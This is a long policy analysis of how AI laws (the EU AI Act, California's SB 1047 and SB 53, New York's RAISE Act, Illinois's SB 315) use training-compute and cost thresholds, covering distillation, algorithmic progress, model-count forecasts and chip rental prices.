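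Developers use roughly 10^23 operations of compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The eight models the Commission examined used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute because its developer trained it on much less data than some of the others did. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that research models from universities and non-profits were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

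The indicator is not conclusive. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be. The indicator also covers many models well below the frontier. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

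Many companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Commission did not want each of them to take on the duties of the original developer. A company therefore normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

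If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that modifies a very large model without knowing its compute therefore faces a lower limit than one that knows it.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process in a larger model, so a fixed limit would have penalised companies for modifying large models. Anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the limit also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

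The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the limit, a third of the original model's training compute, as high enough to exempt most fine-tuning. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach it. This protects small companies, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Casper and colleagues note that modest further development can substantially change the capabilities of a strong model. Such changes need far less compute than the limit.

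The rule can also leave a model that passes 10^25 operations without a provider who has to report it. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Neither has to report the model, because the first company does not have to count the second's work and the second added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk.

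### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute that the teacher's training required. The student's own training compute then understates what it can do.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues argue that the true figure was much higher because V3 learned from R1, a stronger model whose costs DeepSeek left out. But DeepSeek also built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, so it is difficult to say how much of R1's cost belongs to V3.

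Suppose a teacher model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It then uses 10^24 to write private training data for a student model, whose own training takes 6 × 10^24. Under the American rules, the student's total is 6 × 10^24 operations, or 7 × 10^24 with the synthetic data, which is far below the threshold. If the same company trained both models, the teacher makes it a frontier developer. But under the House bill, the safety framework that a large developer must publish has to cover only its frontier models, so it could leave out the student.

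The European Commission excludes the teacher's training but includes the private data, which gives a total of 7 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. Harned points out that a company could keep the teacher off the EU market and sell only the student there. The guidelines might address this, because they list distillation among the ways a developer may continue to develop a model, and they treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If so, a student distilled from a company's own teacher could inherit the teacher's classification. The Commission has not explained how this fits with leaving the teacher out of the student's total.

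Casper and colleagues would count 2.07 × 10^26 operations if the developer trained the teacher itself, but far fewer if someone else did. A developer that buys answers from another company's model counts the compute used to produce them, and one that downloads an open teacher does not count the teacher's training at all. Even their broad count would therefore miss a small company that distils a rival's model.

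Adding all of the teacher's compute to every student's total would cause the opposite error. A tiny phone model trained from the same teacher could learn only a little of what the teacher can do, but would still count as more than 2 × 10^26 operations. The right figure lies between the student's compute and the combined total, depending on the student's size and how it learned, and none of these rules estimates it. New York's original RAISE Act avoided the problem by expressly covering some distilled models.

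As Harned notes, the AI Act's systemic-risk duties also apply to any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But the European Commission currently requires developers to notify it only when a model crosses the 10^25 threshold or when a company modifies a high-impact model by more than a third. A company that distils a powerful student model below 10^25 has no duty to report it, so the Commission would have to discover the model itself or hear about it from its scientific panel.

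## How a fixed compute line drifts as algorithms improve

A legal line of 10^25 or 10^26 operations stays fixed while AI development moves on. Developers spend more on training every year, so more models end up above the line. Researchers also find better training methods, so developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, and abilities that once took a run above the line become available below it. Raising the line would cover fewer models but miss more of the capable ones. Lowering it would catch more of those but also cover more models overall.

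### How many models cross the line

The April 2025 forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to project how much training compute future releases will use, then counts the releases above each legal threshold. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148). A threshold set relative to the largest training run would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, so most of the growth above the fixed thresholds comes from models well behind the frontier.

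By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU line of 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. It put only two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (released in February 2025) at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that can require developers to report their compute should get more accurate figures.

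Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying investment in the largest computing cluster by computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run. It then estimates the compute of the year's other models relative to that run, based on the distribution from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed a threshold. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, investment soon levels off, and in the aggressive one, there is a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

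| Notable models above 10^26 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median count reaches 80 by 2028, up to a year sooner than in the April forecast. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so they are not independent. Both could also be too low, because the database covers only notable models. Epoch AI estimates that, for thresholds far below the frontier, the true number of models could be four times its projection. It also counts models that share a base as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once.

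Chip supply could slow the growth of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the largest training run can grow 4.6-fold a year only by using a rising share of that computing power. But slower growth would do little to keep models below 10^26, which Epoch AI expects to be the average training compute of a notable model by 2030.

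For a duty such as Illinois's annual audit, the number of companies matters more than the number of models. Twelve developers made the 33 models above 10^25, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. A forecast of 165 models therefore implies far fewer than 165 regulated companies, though how many is uncertain.

### The same ability from fewer operations

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with half the compute, it is twice as efficient.

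Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast this efficiency improves in pretraining. They gathered about 230 usable language models from 2012 to 2023, whose training compute differed by a factor of more than 100 million. For each model they knew the loss on standard collections of text, the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D). They began with a scaling law:

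loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho and colleagues fitted the constants A, B, α and β to the data. They modeled better algorithms as growth in "effective" parameters (N) and "effective" data (D), each rising by a steady percentage a year even when the real quantities stay the same. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that made good predictions for models left out of the fit.

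In the chosen version, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold growth a year, which other researchers usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI quotes the same range when it describes the pace of algorithmic progress as uncertain.

This estimate concerns loss, so it does not measure how fast the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill is falling. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning.

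*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes both the size and the smoothness of the trend. The 2024 rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the later paper's experiments leave a gap of at least 290-fold. On a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, the later paper attributes 72% of the gain it measures to the switch from LSTMs (an older network design) to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

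The gain also depends on scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, it could be as little as 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Such a run is ten billion times smaller than the American line, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly the compute needed for a frontier capability will fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The unevenness of progress matters more for legislation. If progress comes in bursts, a line could work well for years and then fail within months of a new design, and an average rate would poorly predict the change over any particular three-year period.

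Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by what models can do. A single benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all of them on one scale:

score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability. They estimate algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty, and describe this as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Part of the difference may come from what the two studies measure, since benchmark scores also reflect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

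On the capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-5 scores 2.65, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scores 2.47. EU negotiators had GPT-4 in mind when they set their line at 10^25 operations, but Epoch AI thinks o4-mini took fewer than that to train. If so, a model below the line achieved more than 80% of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Part of that gain comes from the extra computation o4-mini uses to reason before it answers, rather than from better training methods.

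A single capability score hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, does better on one coding benchmark than its overall score predicts. Lawmakers writing a law about biological weapons would need to know how fast the compute required for a model to help make them is falling, and neither study measures that.

In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave a much higher figure of 16- to 60-fold a year. It estimated catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level that a leading model has already reached. Unlike the leader, followers know that the goal is achievable and may be able to train on the stronger model's outputs, so catch-up progress is a better measure of how quickly a capability spreads than of how quickly methods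 improve at the frontier.

Limiting compute probably wouldn't stop algorithms from improving. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could still have developed about half of them under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations, in many cases because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett counts only published experiments, so the true compute totals are higher. Among the innovations that did use significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap could slow research more in future.

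### Matching a 10^26 model three years later

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of r every year. After t years:

compute needed = 10^26 / r^t

If algorithms improve threefold each year, the requirement after three years is 10^26 / 27, or 3.7 × 10^24 operations. If they improve sixfold each year, it is 10^26 / 216, or 4.6 × 10^23 operations.

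| Annual improvement | Compute needed after three years | Time until it falls below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (low end of the 2024 range) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16-fold (catch-up, low) | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60-fold (catch-up, high) | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At the threefold rate, the later model uses a little over a third of the compute that would trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk. At the sixfold rate, it uses less than a twentieth but still exceeds the European Commission's 10^23 indicator, so its developer would have only the lighter EU duties unless the model met the Act's capability test. In both cases it is far below the American line.

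The uncertainty in a single study's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is enough to change whether the EU line covers the model. At 1.8-fold a year, the model would still be above the line after three years, but at 5.3-fold it would need only 6.7 × 10^23 operations, which is below the line.

The catch-up rates become implausible when extended to three years. At 60-fold a year, matching a 10^26 model would by then take about one seven-hundredth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Those two rows are more useful for the first year, when they suggest that followers could match a leading model with less than a tenth of its compute.

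At the threefold rate, a model equivalent to one from a 10^26 run using the methods of February 2025, when Grok-3 was released, could be trained with compute below the EU line by about March 2027. At the sixfold rate, this was already possible by about May 2026.

### Wider access and better performance

Better algorithms also let a training run at the line produce a more capable model. After three years of threefold annual improvement, 10^26 operations do the work that 2.7 × 10^27 would have done with the original methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets a better model for the same investment. The paper's analysis also includes cheaper chips, but both effects would occur if only algorithms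 improved.

Suppose that three developers can use slightly more than 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations to train a model, and that some dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 operations with today's methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the largest developer can reach that capability after about one year, the middle developer after three and the smallest after five. By the time the middle developer reaches it, the largest can train a model that would take about 3 × 10^27 operations with today's methods.

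A line at 10^26 always covers the largest developer, which reaches the dangerous capability first, but never covers the other two, which reach it later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time. The delay before smaller developers catch up gives governments time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or getting software flaws fixed.

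That delay may be shorter than in the example, where a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about two years behind. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The open-weight model's developer may well have had more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, and distillation could also shorten the gap. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people need no training compute to use it.

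The result changes if some of Pilz and colleagues' simplifying assumptions fail. One is that all developers benefit equally from better algorithms, but the leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead. That lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. If a model can already guide a beginner through every step of making a particular toxin, a stronger model adds little to that danger, and smaller developers eventually reach the same point.

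### A level of danger or the leading models

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, argues that fixed compute lines increasingly fail to match the models they were meant to cover. It notes that a line intended for a handful of models is on course to cover a couple of hundred, while developers can build similarly capable models with less compute. The think tank wants the definition updated over time so that it stays focused on the relatively small number of models whose capabilities justify exceptional regulation.

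This proposal aims both to regulate only a small number of models and to cover the dangerous ones, and these aims can conflict. If 200 models can each help someone make a biological weapon, a definition that covers only a few models will leave out most of the dangerous ones. Whether a fixed compute line still serves its purpose depends on which aim the law has.

If a law is meant to cover models above an absolute level of danger, such as the ability to help a beginner make a toxin, a fixed compute line fails when models below it gain that ability. The growing number of models above the line is not a failure, because better methods will make a typical general-purpose model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2025. If the earlier model deserved scrutiny, so does the later one. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the line would have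 to fall from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 operations over three years to keep covering the same ability.

A law may instead aim at the leading models of the day, because new and poorly understood abilities tend to appear there first. Models that match an older frontier matter less under such a law. Better algorithms have little effect on how well the line identifies the leading models if all developers share them, since the largest runs should still produce the strongest models. Growing budgets have a larger effect. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, it will use about 97 times as much compute after three years as a line that started at the frontier. The line would have to rise from 10^26 to nearly 10^28 to keep up. By then, the line needed to track the leading models would be about 2,600 times higher than the line needed to track an absolute level of danger,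 so no single number could do both.

The existing laws do not fit either aim neatly. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the American state laws define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which are absolute harms. As algorithms improve, the main problem for these laws will be dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act's capability test is relative, but its presumption uses a fixed line of 10^25. Epoch AI's median projection puts the first model above 10^28, a thousand times the EU line, in 2028. Many of the 165 models forecast to be above 10^25 by then would be far from the frontier but still fall under the presumption, unless the Commission used its power to change the threshold.

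The danger posed by a given level of capability can also change over time. In cybersecurity, a model that was dangerous in one year may be much less so two years later, once defenders with stronger models have fixed the flaws it could find. A model's distance from the frontier is therefore a reasonable guide to its danger here. Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If so, a model that could help design such an agent in 2025 would be about as dangerous in 2028, when developers might build its equivalent with a small fraction of the compute.

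## The cost of a training run

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, while changes in the chip market affect the cost of each operation. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York deleted the dollar figures from the RAISE Act in March 2026, nine months before the act was due to take effect.

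### What a run costs

The rental cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it used multiplied by the price of renting a chip for an hour. A company that owns its chips can instead calculate an amortised cost by spreading the purchase price over the chips' useful life, charging the run for the hours it used, and adding electricity. The full development cost also includes research, failed runs, data and salaries.

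These figures can differ widely for one model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which used 30.84 million H100-hours. In July 2026, an hour on an H100 cost from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures that are closer together for mid-October, $2.74 for an index of transactions at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) and $3.53 for the median advertised price. The table applies these prices to Meta's chip-hours. Its first row assumes an owner paid $40,000 for each chip, including a share of the servers and networking, and used it for six years.

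| Basis | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the Llama run |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips, before electricity (assumed) | $0.76 | $23 million |
| Lowest rental price, July 2026 | $1.38 | $43 million |
| Transaction index, October 2026 | $2.74 | $85 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $109 million |
| Highest rental price, July 2026 | $12.29 | $379 million |

A $100 million threshold would cover this run at advertised prices but not at transaction prices. The gap between the cost of owning chips and the cost of renting them has probably widened during 2026. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, found rental prices 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips lost value steadily over six years.

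DeepSeek's widely quoted figure for its V3 model, $5.6 million, is a rental cost. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final run and leaves out earlier research, experiments, salaries and the teacher model. At the October 2026 transaction price for an H100, the same chip-hours would cost $7.6 million. Neither number is an estimate of what a new company would have to spend to build V3 from nothing.

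A law based on full development cost would need rules for dividing salaries and shared research among models. Even Casper and colleagues, who favor a broad count, exclude human labor and hardware purchases from their definition of development. Both American bills used the rental cost.

### SB 1047

According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of state senator Scott Wiener's bill, a developer could produce a "covered model" in two ways:

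- by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million
- by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million

Developers would have calculated both costs from the average market price of cloud computing when the work began. Later price changes would not have altered a model's status, and a company with its own chips or a large discount would have had to use the same price as everyone else. Developers would also have needed to know early whether the rules covered a model, because before training started they would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely.

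The bill made the compute threshold easier to change than the cost threshold. From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have replaced the compute figures with its own. The dollar amounts would have risen only with the state's consumer price index, and Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, also reads the bill as giving the agency no power to adjust them. If the agency had learned that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations were dangerous and had lowered the compute threshold to match, the bill still would not have covered them, because such a run costs about $57 million at the October 2026 transaction price, which is below the cost threshold.

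In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using either cost or the number of computations as a threshold. He wrote that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions, while ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

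Newsom was right that a cost threshold misses dangerous small models, as the drug-discovery program MegaSyn shows. But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left California covering none. His point about the settings where a model is used is weaker for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous whether its developer sells it as a medical adviser or a homework helper. His objection about smaller models applies equally to SB 53, which has no cost test and which he signed a year later.

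### The RAISE Act before and after March 2026

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost more narrowly than SB 1047 did. It counted only the computation in the final training run, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. The developer would make a reasonable assessment of this cost. "Published" seems to mean advertised prices, which in October 2026 were 29% higher than transaction prices. If a developer spends $90 million on pretraining and another $20 million on reinforcement learning, it could be disputed whether the "final training run" includes both.

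A smaller model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if it had similar or equivalent capabilities and its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Such a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would have qualified, since that much compute costs about $15 million at the October 2026 advertised price. A phone model with a fraction of its teacher's ability would not have qualified.

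This clause covered less than it seems to. The Act imposed duties on "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $15 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. It would have had to make about seven such models before the duties applied. The clause mainly stopped a large developer from treating its own distilled models as exempt. It would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, because neither V3 nor its teacher, which shares V3's base model, seems to have come near 10^26 operations.

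In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the Act if legislators rewrote it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her draft replaced the whole bill with text nearly identical to California's SB 53. Legislators won a few stricter provisions, according to City & State New York (2025), but SB 53 remained the base. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that they removed the dollar test for frontier models and the distillation clause. The amended text from the New York State Senate covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations and uses a revenue test to distinguish large developers from others.

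Hochul gave two reasons for the rewrite. In her signing memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She also said that following California created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change as a way to reduce the patchwork of state rules. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, attributed the rewrite to pressure from large technology companies.

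None of these explanations is about cost as a metric. The complaint about specificity fits the dollar test poorly, since the Act specified which run to count and which market and date to use. Consistency is a better reason, because a shared definition spares developers a separate calculation for New York, but that reason would have supported any test California used.

The change did affect which companies bear the heavier duties. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes that the cost test would have covered companies that train very large models but have no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's start-up Safe Superintelligence.

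### What 10^26 operations cost in 2026

The rental cost of a run follows from the hardware method of counting compute:

cost = operations ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second, close to the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that, about what Meta achieved with Llama. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. They cost $139 million at $2 an hour and less than $100 million at any price below $1.44 an hour.

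| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38 (lowest, July 2026) | $96 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $190 million | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October 2026) | $245 million | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| $12.29 (highest, July 2026) | $853 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |

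At average prices in late 2026, adding a $100 million cost condition to a threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude no models, because any training run above the threshold costs far more than that. The condition might have mattered in 2024, when 10^26 operations cost $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate. At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before SB 1047 covered its model.

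The $10 million cost threshold in SB 1047's fine-tuning test, by contrast, would have made no difference at any price in the table. Reaching the test's compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours, which cost less than $10 million only if the price falls below $0.48 per chip-hour.

Because prices vary, the average depends on whether each provider is weighted equally or those that rent out more chips are given more weight. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one solution, an hourly weighted average of prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, together with surveys of longer contracts. A statute could name such an index, but both bills left the assessment to the developer.

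### Prices that fell and then rose

Rental prices for the H100 fell after its launch in 2023. Amazon cut its price by about 44% in June 2025, and by late that year some smaller providers charged as little as $1.49 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*. In spring 2026, however, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40%, and attributed the increase to demand for Anthropic's models, the growing use of open models and new funding for AI companies. Later that year, Asianet Newsable reported increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200.

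A chip's rated speed doesn't depend on its rent, so if utilisation holds steady, a 35% rise in the price per hour raises the price per operation by 35%. Newer chips normally lower the price per operation, but in 2026 they only partly offset the rise in rents. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200 from 1 October. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.3 times the H100's speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so an operation on the B200 cost about 17% less. Nebius's latest price increase, 17% for the H100 and 19% for the B200, was at least as large as that saving. The B200's price kept climbing, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52 an hour in late November.

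The chip shortage may not last, so a statute based on 2026 prices could become outdated as soon as supply catches up with demand. A statute that assumed falling prices, however, would have been wrong in 2026.

### A dollar floor under a compute line

When a law requires both more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million, the amount of compute that a developer can use without coverage is the larger of two numbers:

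uncovered compute = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

Falling prices raise this limit, but rising prices have no effect on it because the compute condition keeps it from going below 10^26. The next table starts from the October 2026 transaction price and assumes, for illustration, that the price per operation then falls by 30% a year.

| October | Price of an H100-hour or its equivalent | Cost of 10^26 operations | Uncovered compute |
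|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.74 | $190 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $1.34 | $93 million | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $0.66 | $46 million | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 2032 | $0.32 | $22 million | 4.5 × 10^26 |

Once the dollar condition sets the limit, the limit rises about 1.4-fold a year. A rising limit suits a law meant to cover the leading models of the day, but this one rises far more slowly than the largest training run, which grows 4.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's median scenario.

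If the law is meant to cover models above an absolute level of danger, a cost limit has the wrong effect, because it exempts increasingly capable models over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the 2.2 × 10^26 operations exempt in 2030 would be equivalent to about 1.8 × 10^28 operations using 2026 methods. Adjusting the limit for inflation each year, as in SB 1047, would raise it slightly further.

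If either threshold were enough to trigger coverage, as Casper and colleagues recommend, the dollar test would add models instead of removing them, and each test could cover models that the other missed because of error or fraud. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computation produced them, but it has an invoice for them. Under the two bills, a developer could have escaped coverage by understating either figure.

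### Cost as the only test

A law with only a cost test has a different weakness. As market prices rise or fall, the same training run can move above or below the threshold. Suppose a company trained a model with $80 million of H100 time in January 2026. A rival that repeated the run after prices had risen 35% would pay $108 million. A $100 million test would cover only the rival's model, although both models have the same abilities.

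Cost also depends on how efficiently a company uses its chips. Suppose two developers each train the same model with 4.5 × 10^25 operations and pay $2.74 per chip-hour. At 30% utilisation, the first needs about 42 million chip-hours, which cost $114 million. At 45%, the second needs 28 million, which cost $76 million. Only the less efficient developer would be above the cost threshold. An operation count calculated from the model's design would be the same for both.

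Cost therefore tracks the effort that went into a model, and it has the same problems as compute when used to judge ability. At equal prices and utilisation, Falcon 180B would have cost about five times as much to train as Llama-3 8B, which is the better model.

Using a standard market price removes some of these distortions because it ignores private discounts and the difference between owning and renting. It cannot remove the effect of a general price change, because that change is part of the market price.

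### Sparing small developers

The main argument for a cost test is that it protects small companies. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported Wiener's argument that SB 1047 would exempt most smaller start-ups because it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties under the bill.

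Over time, a dollar floor exempts smaller developers more reliably than a compute threshold alone. Under the assumptions in the last table, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $22 million in 2032. Some start-ups and perhaps a few universities could afford that, and the floor would keep them exempt.

A dollar figure for each model is a poor guide to the size of the company. A technology giant could train ten models for $90 million each, and none would count as a frontier model under either bill. The original RAISE Act's company-wide total would not have covered the company either, because it counted only spending on frontier models. The giant could afford to comply much more easily than a start-up that spent $110 million of its investors' money on a single run.

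The other defence of a cost threshold is that people understand money. All founders know roughly what their training run cost, but few know how many operations it used. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, reduces most of the bill's scope to two dollar amounts, $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning. Small companies could safely rely on this shorthand, even though it left out the operation counts, because the bill covered a new model only if it met both the compute and cost conditions. A company that had spent far less than $100 million on training could therefore conclude that its new model was exempt without counting operations.

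The difficulties with averages and published prices matter only to developers near the line, and a company spending close to $100 million on a training run can pay someone to do the calculation. A cost threshold is therefore simple for smaller developers, who most need it to be. This matters most when the duties are expensive, like the annual independent audit in SB 1047. For a cheap duty such as reporting a serious incident, a small company needs less protection, and exempting it may leave the state unaware of a dangerous model.

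## The size of the developer: revenue and development spending

A threshold on the cost of each training run protects small companies only roughly, because a technology giant can train cheap models and a start-up can spend all its money on one expensive run. American legislators have since turned to company size. State laws still use a compute threshold to identify frontier developers, but a developer's size then determines how much it has to do.

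### The $500 million line in three states

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two-step rule. A company that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. The lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model and reporting serious incidents, apply to all frontier developers. Large ones must also publish a full safety framework, and in Illinois they must pay for an annual audit.

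A company can work out its status when it starts training. It already knows last year's revenue, and SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the start.

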